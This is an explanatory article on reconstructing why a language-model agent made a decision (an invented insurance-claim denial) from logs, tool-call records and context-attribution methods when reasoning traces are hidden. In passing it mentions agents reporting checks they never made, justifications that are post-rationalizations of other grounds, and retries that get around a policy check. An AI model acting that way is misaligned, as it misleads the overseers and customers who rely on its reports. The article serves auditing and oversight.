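# Explaining AI Decisions from Attributions, Retrieval Logs and Tool Calls When the Reasoning Is Not Shown

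## What evidence remains when the reasoning is not shown?

Explaining an AI decision means describing what led the system to a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or a letter turning down an insurance claim. Many such systems now run on language models, programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue the text they receive. Recent models often write out working text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. Reading the trace would be the obvious way to explain the decision, though it may not give the real grounds, but often only the company that runs the model can read it. The remaining evidence includes the documents the system looked up, the outside programs it called and what they returned, and *attributions*, which are scores that estimate how much each piece of input contributed to the output.

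### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After the words "The claim is", it might give "denied" 0.7 and "approved" 0.2, with the remainder spread thinly over everything else. Software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it, and the model computes again. Because of the draw, the same input can lead to different outputs. The probability of a whole output $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, is the product of the steps:

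$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $c$ is the *context*, all the text available to the model when it starts to write, such as instructions, messages, documents and notes. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it learned. In ordinary use the weights stay the same from one request to the next, so anything specific to a case must come from the context.

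Part of the context often comes from retrieval, in which a search program compares the request with a store of documents and pastes in the passages that match best. The model processes these passages like any other text in the context.

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with outside programs, called tools. The model writes a structured request (a *tool call*), software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then makes another call or gives a final answer. The ordered record of these steps is the agent's *trajectory*. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a weather function with latitude 48.8566 and longitude 2.3522, the developer's code fetches the data, and the model replies that it is 16.3°C. The trajectory has an item of type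 "reasoning" just before the call, but its summary is empty, so the developer can see the coordinates but no explanation of why the model made the call.

### An invented insurance claim

In an invented case where the reasons matter, an insurer's AI agent handles a claim for water damage. When it decides, its context holds the customer's message, a plumber's report that a tool returned, a policy clause that a search retrieved, and a stored note. The plumber found a slow leak, and the clause excludes gradual leaks. According to the note, the customer made two claims last year. The agent denies the claim, and the denial letter cites the clause.

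The decision may have rested on the clause, the note, or both. If it rested on the clause, any customer with a slow leak would have received the same letter. If it rested on the note, a customer with a clean record would have been paid, and the clause was only a respectable justification. If it rested on both, the clause might have left some room for discretion, and the note might have led to the refusal. All three possibilities start from the same inputs and can produce the same letter, word for word.

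### Why the trace is missing

For a company that rents its model, the most common obstacle to reading the reasoning is the provider. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can request a *reasoning summary*, which a different model writes, but it is off by default on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Developers also receive an encrypted copy of the full trace, which they can send back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. An insurer that archives every response may therefore have a complete copy of the reasoning behind a denial but be unable to read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help either, because Anthropic warns that several models may refuse such a request.

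OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning either, and it provides summaries only to developers who opt in. Google offers summaries of the "thoughts" of its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, along with an encrypted version of the reasoning that developers pass back much as they do with Claude. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers who do not request summaries receive only the final output.

AI companies withhold reasoning partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI strips reasoning from a conversation when the developer switches to another model family or organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic cites the more general aim of preventing misuse.

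Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever operates OpenAI's open-weight family, gpt-oss, can see its raw reasoning trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI advises operators not to show the trace to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. An insurer's customer may therefore not see the reasoning even when the insurer uses an open-weight model. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven providers as of March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned raw reasoning both in their apps and to developers, while xAI's developer interface returned none. The paper also lists Anthropic as returning raw reasoning to developers, but according to Anthropic's current guide, it does not.

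Text that looks like a summary of the model's reasoning may instead be a progress note. Several recent Claude models can write these short notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. If the developer has asked for summaries, the notes arrive in the same format as summarized reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart. An investigator going through the insurer's archive might find "The report describes a slow leak; checking the exclusions" and mistake this status update for part of the reasoning.

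Sometimes the reasoning is missing because the operator did not keep it. A company that runs an open-weight model could save every token but may keep only the final letter, to save space or to limit the personal data it holds. An organisation that rents a model can arrange for the provider to keep nothing. Under that arrangement, OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. If the organisation also deletes its encrypted copy, no record of the reasoning remains.

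Sometimes the model never wrote any reasoning. Claude can skip its thinking on a simple request. Google tells developers that thinking is unnecessary for straightforward jobs such as fact retrieval or classification, and sorting claims into "pay" and "deny" can look like classification. Some OpenAI models let developers turn reasoning off, though the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, do not.

An empty summary alone does not distinguish these situations. Google lists several causes, including a request too simple to need much reasoning and a developer who turned summaries off. The token count is more informative. When OpenAI had its o4-mini model tell a joke, 128 of the response's 148 output tokens were reasoning that the developer never saw. From a count like that, a reader can tell that the model reasoned and roughly at what length, but not what the reasoning contained.

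### Levels of access

How much anyone can find out about the denied claim depends on what they can get their hands on.

| Access | What the explainer can do | Evidence this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stored logs only | Read what entered the context, which tools the agent called, what came back and what the agent wrote | Retrieval logs, tool-call records, the trajectory |
| Ability to rerun the system | Run the recorded inputs again, unchanged or with one thing altered; question the model | How often the decision changes; the model's self-reports |
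| Output probabilities | Read the probability the model gave to each token | Finer measures of how much each piece of context raised or lowered the chance of an output |
| Weights | Inspect and alter the model's internal computations | Internal signals behind an output; with the training data as well, attribution to training examples |

The customer has only the letter, which is less than the evidence in the first row. The insurer has the logs, if it kept them, and can usually rerun the system. The provider of a closed model has the weights, but they are of little use for explaining one denial unless somebody also saved the context, because nobody can rerun the decision without its inputs.

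With logs alone, an investigator can establish that the note was in the context before the agent decided. If the note had been absent, the investigator could have ruled it out as a cause. But the clause was in the context too, and the logs cannot show which of them led to the decision. An insurer with thousands of slow-leak claims on file could compare denial rates for customers with and without such notes. That comparison would be suggestive at best, because customers who claim often may have older pipes or file weaker claims.

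A rerun is closer to an experiment. The insurer removes the note, leaves everything else unchanged and sees whether the agent still denies the claim. Because the agent's output is partly random, one run is weak evidence, so the investigator repeats it and counts the denials. If the true rate of denial is $p$, the rate observed over $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 100$ that is five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large effect of the note but not a small one. Developers could once reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's current models reject any value except the default.

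Providers also restrict the editing of past conversations, which such an experiment requires. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's interface drops a stored piece of reasoning if the developer has rewritten something that came before it, such as an earlier tool result. A similar change to a Claude conversation can produce an error. These restrictions matter less here because the experiment should not reuse reasoning that the model wrote after reading the note. That reasoning may already reflect the note, so deleting the note and keeping the reasoning might not remove all of the note's influence. OpenAI's rule would still allow this in some cases, since deleting a whole item does not by itself cause the reasoning to be dropped. A clean test restarts from the point before the model read the note and has it reason again without the note.

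Output probabilities can save many of these runs. If the model answers without reasoning first, a single computation gives the chance of "denied" with the note and another gives it without. Hidden reasoning spoils the shortcut. Write $r$ for a possible reasoning trace, and the chance of a denial becomes an average over all the traces the model might have written:

$$P(\text{deny} \mid c) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid c)\, P(\text{deny} \mid c, r)$$

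A probability read from the final letter is only the last factor, for the one trace that occurred. If that trace ended in a decision to deny, the factor will be close to 1 whether the clause or the note led to that decision. The investigator has to return to sampling to estimate the sum.

Providers of many hosted models do not release logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. The same user still got some logprobs from GPT-5.1, so the restriction has had exceptions. Anthropic offers an interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models, but its logprobs field is always empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility guide.

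An insurer that runs an open-weight model faces none of these restrictions. It can read every probability and every token of the trace, and it can inspect the model's internal computation. However, it cannot recover any information about the original run that it did not save.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

More access yields more evidence, but someone still has to turn that evidence into an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. It is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

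An explanation can help users without reflecting how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People will make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking highlight is a good sign that the answer is correct, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The system would score well on a test of whether explanations help users or whether users like them.

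Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in settings like a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and assumes the model based its prediction on those reasons.

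The same is true of the insurer's letter. A claims manager who checks it will find that the plumber reported a slow leak and that the clause excludes slow leaks. The manager will be satisfied because the report fits the clause, but it would fit just as well if the note had decided the claim. Checking the letter more carefully against the policy would make the manager more confident without revealing the note.

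Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because nobody can observe a model's "true reasoning" and compare an explanation with it. One common test is to erase the part of the input that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test assumes the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. It may well be false in the insurance case, where the clause might matter only because the plumber found a slow leak. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds the problem still open six years later. The available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across models and tasks.

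An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and has to leave things out, so perfect faithfulness is too much to expect. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can differ between models, tasks and single inputs. For the denied claim, the required degree is fairly clear. The explanation can leave out nearly everything that happened inside the model, as long as it is right about whether the customer would have been paid if the note had not been there.

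## What do retrieval logs and tool-call records prove?

Stored logs are the easiest evidence to obtain because the software around the model can write them without the model provider's help. A *retrieval log* records what the agent searched for, which passages came back and which of them went into the context. A tool-call record contains each call and its result. For the denied water-damage claim, these records can rule out some explanations and show where a particular number came from.

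### The fields of a full record

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is the nearest thing to a common format for these records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their operation. The basic unit of its records is the *span*, an entry for one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. Each model call, search and tool run gets its own span.

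| Item | What the conventions provide | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | Text of the query | No, opt-in |
| Candidate passages | An identifier and a relevance score for each document | No, opt-in |
| Passages placed in the context | The messages sent to the model, in order | No, opt-in |
| Document version | Not among the properties they ask for | No |
| Tool name | Name, type and an identifier for the call | Recommended |
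| Arguments and returned values | Both in full | No, opt-in |
| Errors | Type of error | Required if the operation failed |
| Times | Start and end of each span | Yes |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that answered | Yes, where available |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit and similar | Recommended |

OpenTelemetry's opt-in fields stay empty unless the developer turns them on, because prompts and outputs are often long and sensitive. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. The conventions do not yet define a common format for that reference.

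On default settings, the insurer's log would show that the agent searched a policy database, that a tool for fetching reports ran successfully, and that the model received, say, 3,100 tokens. It would contain no text from the report, the clause or the note. But if the insurer pieced the context together from other files and got only 3,060 tokens, the logged count would show that 40 tokens were missing, which is about the length of the note.

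The format is unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the retrieval span was added only in version 1.40. In June 2026 the project moved its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository, and it no longer maintains the old page, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that, as of 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and the new repository had no official release. The table above follows a version from before the move, so details may change.

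Support for the conventions is uneven. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting developers export OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude Platform. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, describes the feature as a public beta. Honeycomb, which sells trace-analysis software, tells customers that these traces already follow the conventions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows them only in part. It records the model and the tool name but omits token usage and the agent's name. Adding recording to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents do much of that work. Anyone reading a log therefore needs to know what the logging software was set up to record before treating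 an empty field as evidence that nothing happened.

### Reading the insurer's log

An invented log of the denial might look like this with every opt-in field turned on. The table omits the intermediate model calls, each of which produced the next search or tool call.

| Step | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Context at the start | Customer's message about claim WD-48213; stored note: "Two claims last year, latest WD-39902" |
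| 2 | 10:02:09 | Tool call: look up claim | Argument: WD-48213. Result: policy HP-20, plumber's report PR-77190 |
| 3 | 10:02:12 | Tool call: fetch report | Argument: PR-77190. Result: "Slow leak at a pipe joint" |
| 4 | 10:02:16 | Search of policy documents | Query: "HP-20 gradual leak exclusion". Candidates: clause 4.2 (score 0.91), clause 6.1 (0.78) |
| 5 | 10:02:18 | Final model call | Input: everything from steps 1 to 3, plus the text of clause 4.2 |
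| 6 | 10:02:31 | Tool call: set claim status | Arguments: WD-48213, "denied" |

Step 5 proves that the text of clause 4.2, the exclusion for gradual leaks, was available to the model when it denied the claim. The search at step 4 could not prove this alone, because software often gives the model only some of the passages a search returns. A search span that follows the conventions may identify the clause only by a code, while the model call contains its words. The investigator then needs a copy of the clause as it stood that day to connect the two entries.

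Suppose clause 6.1 covers leaks hidden inside walls. The search returned it, but the software never placed it in the context. The agent cannot have read it there, and the insurer could not truthfully tell the customer that the agent had weighed it and found it inapplicable. The model may still have learned the clause's wording in training if the policy is public. Ruling out the context also requires the full input of every model call, because a passage that the software removed before step 5 could still have affected an earlier step.

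The order of events can also refute an explanation. If the agent had set the status to "denied" before it searched the policy, the clause could not have caused the denial, and the letter's citation of it would be a *post-rationalization*, a reason attached to an output produced on other grounds. In the log above, the search comes first. That order is consistent with the clause deciding the matter, but also with the model settling on a denial in its hidden reasoning at step 3 and then looking for a clause to support it. Timestamps do not reliably show the order of entries a fraction of a second apart, because different machines' clocks may disagree. The recorded input of each model call is better evidence of what the model had received by then.

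### Tracing a claim number

A log can also show where a value in a tool call came from. At step 6 the agent changed the status of claim WD-48213. Searching the log backwards for that number finds it in the lookup at step 2 and then in the customer's message, where it first appeared. The report number PR-77190 first appeared in the result of step 2, so the customer did not supply it.

These matches are convincing because the values are hard to hit by chance. If an argument were an arbitrary value from $N$ equally likely possibilities, and the context contained $m$ distinct values of the same kind, the chance of an accidental match would be

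$$P(\text{accidental match}) = \frac{m}{N}$$

For five-digit numbers, $N$ is 100,000, so even with 50 of them in the context the chance is 0.05%. If an argument can only be "approved" or "denied", a match is almost no evidence, because both words probably appear in the policy.

If the agent had instead changed the status of WD-39902, a number that appears only in the stored note, the investigator could conclude from the log alone that the note had affected this action. Few other patterns in a log support a conclusion about influence so directly. But the conclusion would cover only where the number came from, and the investigator still could not tell from the log why the agent chose "denied".

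Matching fails when the model rewrites a value. The word "gradual" in the search query does not appear in steps 1 to 3, where the plumber wrote "slow", so it came from the model's own vocabulary or its hidden reasoning. A payout of £1,150 would match nothing if the agent had subtracted a £250 excess from a £1,400 estimate. Also, if the claim number had appeared in both the message and the note, a match would not show which copy the model had used.

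### Presence is not influence

The clause and the note were both in the context at step 5, and no field in the log records which mattered more. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* describes the same problem with an agent that looks up the order history, checks the return window, retrieves the policy and refuses a refund. Three weeks later, an engineer can retrieve every step and still be unable to tell the customer why they led to a refusal. In conventional software, the engineer could have followed the program's branches from the inputs to the result, but a language model has no such readable branches, and the computation in which it weighs the context is not logged.

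The search program computed the 0.91 relevance score at step 4 by comparing the clause with the query, before the model had read the clause, so such scores can't supply the missing weights. The agent's own statements can't supply them either, since an agent may report a check that it never made. A reader can use the log to detect such a false report, because a tool that ran should have left a record.

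An item can also affect the decision by leading the agent to another item. The note was in the context from the start, so it may have led the agent to look for an exclusion. In that case the clause would have entered the context because of the note, but an investigator who saw the agent search, find the clause and deny the claim would attribute the denial to the clause alone. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. Investigators have to infer those dependencies, and they need methods beyond reading the log to rank earlier steps by influence.

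### Common gaps

When texts are long, the log may not match what the model received. Logging software may cut a message to fit a storage limit, so the model received more than the log contains. The agent's software may also drop old material to keep the context within the model's limit, so the full log contains text that the model did not receive in a later call. Only the full recorded input of a particular model call shows what the model received in that call.

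Redaction can mislead an investigator more than truncation can. OpenTelemetry's conventions let a developer's code modify messages before the logging software records them. Code that strips personal data might well remove a note about a customer's earlier claims. An investigator who trusted the resulting log would rule out the note as a factor, even though it may have decided the case.

Some tools, such as a provider's built-in web search, run on the provider's servers, so the insurer's software cannot record their activity directly. The insurer can log only what the provider includes in its response, which may be less than the full pages the model received.

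The log of the denial contains the text of the note from the agent's memory, but the agent wrote that note in an earlier session, and only that session's log could identify the material it was based on. Nobody can tell from the denial's log whether the note was accurate, or even whether it was about the right person. Nian and colleagues cite research in which an agent serving several users through shared storage applied one user's material to another, with no attacker involved.

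Finally, if the log identifies the clause only as "4.2" and the insurer has since revised its policy, looking up clause 4.2 will return wording the agent never saw. Saving the clause's text in the log avoids this. If the log saves only a fingerprint of the text, as described below, the insurer can detect that the wording has changed but can't recover the old version.

The number of actions an agent takes can also make them hard to reconstruct. Brian Kuan, a developer of logging software whom Zorz interviewed in *Halo-record* (2026), cited a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions in five days. According to Kuan, the company found it impractical to reconstruct them by hand and could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

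### Making a log tamper-evident

An insurer in a dispute has a motive to edit its own records. A *hash chain* makes later edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a change to the text gives a different fingerprint. Each log entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also covers the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two texts end to end. If someone deletes the note from entry 1, that entry no longer matches $h_1$. Recomputing $h_1$ only moves the mismatch to entry 2, whose fingerprint depended on the old $h_1$. To hide the edit, the person has to recompute every fingerprint from $h_1$ to the end of the chain.

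Kuan's open-source package, halo-record, writes hash-chained logs that customers can check themselves. But as Zorz explains, an operator that holds the whole file could delete a day of embarrassing entries and rebuild a chain that passes the check. An outside witness can expose this by periodically storing the number of entries and the latest hash. A rebuilt chain will then not match the stored values, though the operator can still rewrite entries made since the witness last stored them.

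Even a witness cannot help with an entry that was false or missing from the start. If the logging code omits the note when it writes entry 1, the chain will preserve the entry without the note. Logs designed for integrity can also record less detail. Halo-record keeps fingerprints and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments, which protects customers' data but makes it harder to trace a claim number through a longer message.

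### What an auditor would need

Nian and colleagues name five conditions that an agent system's record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on the system. The record must describe the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and it must cover the surrounding phases, such as retries and approvals. It must let an auditor decide whether the system complied with a stated policy and trace responsibility from the user to the tool. Finally, it must be trustworthy. The researchers grade trustworthiness from 0, for a log that anyone can edit undetected, to 3, for one with digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

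Their example of a missing phase is an agent that sends an email after reading customer records. The log includes both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft and that a person approved the second. Without a record of those events, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the rules.

They also prove a small result about policies that a machine can check. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields needed to decide whether policy $\pi$ was followed. If some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every step that could bear on the question, then

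$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log and $\bot$ means "undecidable". If the insurer requires a person to approve each denial but its log has no field for approvals, a million entries will not reveal whether anyone followed the rule. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep. Its practical force is that the insurer has to choose the fields before the disputed decision.

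The framework is better suited to checking compliance than to explaining decisions. No log field can settle whether an insurer followed the rule "Do not hold earlier claims against a customer," because logs don't show how the claims history influenced a decision. But an auditor can check the recorded inputs to see whether it followed the rule "Keep the claims history out of the context when deciding coverage." An insurer that adopted this stricter rule would lose the legitimate uses of the history, but it could use a complete log to show that the note had not entered into the decision.

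The evidence that agents fall short of these conditions is indirect. Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security flaws, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This weakness makes records less trustworthy, but a count of flaws doesn't measure how good the records are. More direct evidence shows that better logging adds little delay. A program that intercepted each tool call, checked it against policy and wrote a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, while a model's response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

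Missing logs are harder to make up for. In one method the paper reports, each agent in a group leaves a hidden statistical signal in its text, which an auditor can later use to work out which agent wrote what. The method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent, but someone has to install the signal in advance, and it cannot restore a lost tool result or establish compliance. Nian and colleagues also propose an "Auditability Card", a short standard disclosure for agent systems that would include what happens when logs are missing. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) find that the research literature has paid too little attention to what agents should record and how to verify it.

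### What developers disclose about deployed agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 stayed empty. The gaps were much worse for safety, where they found no public information for 135 of 240 fields.

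Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Nearly all the indexed agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the visible reasoning may often be a provider's summary. Six agents showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces, so users could read an account of the decision but had little to check it against. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

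These counts describe documentation and what annotators could see in the products. The researchers did not test the agents, and a company may keep good internal logs without mentioning them publicly. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the kind an insurer would likely buy, the researchers could not tell whether individual runs were monitored at all. These agents also combine the work of several companies. On a platform like HubSpot's Breeze, the business configures an agent that HubSpot hosts and that runs on OpenAI's models, and neither the business nor HubSpot can see everything the other contributes. An insurer using such an agent might need records from three companies to reconstruct the six steps of its own denial.

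## Which parts of the input raised the chance of this output?

The log of the denied water-damage claim shows that the clause, the plumber's report and the note about earlier claims were all in the context, but not how much each mattered. An investigator who can run the model again can measure this by removing one piece and seeing how far the probability of a denial falls. Removing a piece this way is an *ablation*, and scoring the pieces of a context by their effect on an output is *context attribution*.

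### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest score is *leave-one-out*. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it as the drop in the log-probability of the recorded output when one piece is missing:

$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = \log P(R \mid C) - \log P(R \mid C \setminus s_i)$$

Here $R$ is the recorded output, $C$ is the full context, and $C \setminus s_i$ is the context without piece $s_i$. The investigator gives the model the shortened context together with the recorded output and reads off the probability of each recorded token. The model generates no new text, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. A context of $n$ pieces takes $n+1$ computations, one with the full context and one for each removal.

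Suppose the insurer's model decides with the single word "deny" and does not reason first. (If it did, the investigator would have to estimate each probability from repeated runs.) The invented figures are:

| Context | Probability of "deny" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything present | 0.90 | |
| Without the clause | 0.60 | ln(0.90/0.60) = ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Without the report | 0.75 | ln(0.90/0.75) = ln 1.2 = 0.18 |
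| Without the note | 0.30 | ln(0.90/0.30) = ln 3 = 1.10 |

The note raised the chance of denial more than any other part of the input, although the denial letter never mentions it. Without the note, the agent would have denied the claim only three times in ten. It would still have denied the claim more than half the time without the clause that the letter cites, so the letter is wrong on the point that matters most to this customer.

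Logarithms turn the probability of a longer output, which is a product over its tokens, into a sum. Each score is also the logarithm of a ratio, so 1.10 means that the note tripled the chance of a denial. It is safer to report the probabilities next to the scores, because a ratio doesn't show how large they are. A piece that raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would score 0.69, more than the clause, while changing the outcome in one case out of a hundred. A score can also be negative if the piece made the output less likely, as a policy line that lets staff make exceptions might.

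The choice of $R$ can determine which part of the input ranks highest. If the investigator scores the whole letter, removing the clause will make the letter's probability fall sharply, because a model that has not received the clause can hardly reproduce its wording. The clause would then rank first even if the note had decided the claim. Scoring only the word "denied" in the letter can instead hide an input's influence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." An investigator who scores the second sentence may find no source for it, because the model could work out the age from its own first sentence. Similarly, once the letter has explained that the policy excludes slow leaks, "denied" is nearly certain whatever the investigator removes from the context. The best target in the insurer's log is the tool call that set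 the claim's status, because the agent made it before writing any justification.

### When two passages contain the same rule

Suppose the search had also returned an FAQ page that repeats the clause. Removing either the clause or the FAQ page leaves the other in the input, so the probability of "deny" stays at 0.90 and each scores ln(0.90/0.90) = 0. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.60, as removing the clause did when it was the only copy. An investigator who relied on the two zero scores would wrongly conclude that the policy wording had nothing to do with the denial.

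The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. A piece's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which someone could put the pieces into the context one by one. For a piece $s_i$ out of $n$,

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus s_i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup s_i) - v(S)\bigr]$$

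where $S$ runs over every possible selection of the other pieces and $v(S)$ is the log-probability of the output given only that selection. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $s_i$. Keep the message, the report and the note in place, and only two orders remain:

| Order | Clause adds | FAQ adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clause, then FAQ | 0.41 | 0 |
| FAQ, then clause | 0 | 0.41 |
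| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each copy gets half of 0.41, the effect of removing both. If five passages repeated the rule, each would get only 0.08, and someone reading a ranked list could overlook the rule. An investigator should therefore add up the scores of passages with the same meaning before ranking them.

Shapley values also help when two pieces of the input work only together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that concludes "Alice is taller than Charlie" from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Removing either premise prevents the conclusion, so leave-one-out credits each with the whole effect, while Shapley values split the effect between them. The clause and the report may also work only together.

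Trying every selection takes too much computation when there are many pieces. With $n$ pieces there are $2^n$ selections, which is 16 for four pieces and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98. In practice people sample some random orders and average over them, and each order still takes about $n$ computations.

### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many pieces of the input at once, at random, and uses regression to work out which removals mattered. This takes far fewer computations than testing the pieces one at a time.

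1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences, and draw random masks. Each mask keeps or drops every sentence with probability one half.
2. For each mask, compute the probability $p$ that the model would produce the original output from the sentences that remain.
3. Convert $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, but a logit can take any value, which makes it easier to fit with a linear formula.
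4. Find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the logits from the masks. The weights are the attribution scores.

Write $v_j$ for mask $j$, a list with a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one dropped. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{j} \bigl(\text{logit}(p_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second, a penalty known as LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ sentences out of $d$ matter, the number of masks needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, so a long context needs only slightly more masks than a short one. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 98 sentences to read and asked it about the weather in Antarctica. With 32 masks, ContextCite traced the answer to two of the sentences. Attribution therefore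 takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer, although the 32 computations can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the same answer.

The scores do not mean quite the same thing as leave-one-out scores. They are on a different scale. In logits, the leave-one-out scores for the denied claim are 3.04 for the note, 1.79 for the clause and 1.10 for the report. More importantly, each mask deletes about half the context, so a weight is an average effect across many incomplete versions of the case, while the insurer wants to know the effect in the version that occurred.

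ContextCite still works when the input repeats information, but less well. One copy of the policy rule makes a difference only when the mask has dropped all the others. With $m$ copies that happens with probability $1/2^{m-1}$, so an unpenalised fit would give each copy that fraction of the full effect. With two copies, each gets a half, as with Shapley values. With five, each gets a sixteenth instead of the fifth that Shapley values would give, and the penalty may shrink that sixteenth to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They advise users to set a few masks aside and check whether the fitted weights predict the results. An insurer should do this routinely, because it takes only a handful of extra computations.

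### Cheaper ways to get the scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel built AttriBoT to estimate leave-one-out scores faster. A model processes text from left to right, so removing the tenth paragraph does not change its internal results for the first nine, and AttriBoT can store and reuse them. In practice, this made the computation 1.6 times as fast. AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

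AttriBoT's largest saving in computation comes from using a small model to score the output of a large model from the same family. It computes how probable the output is under the small model with and without each piece of the input. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. The combined shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and Liu and colleagues report that attributing an answer can then take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Since AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, it would still score both the clause and the FAQ at zero.

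A stand-in would help an insurer that rents a closed model and cannot get its probabilities, but the insurer usually cannot download a small relative of that model either. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared removal scores across different models and found much weaker agreement, with a median fidelity of 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words, where 1 is perfect agreement. Stand-ins may also be less reliable for insurance decisions. Two models may agree about which sentence answers a question because both are good at reading comprehension, but how heavily each counts earlier claims against a customer depends on how its company trained it.

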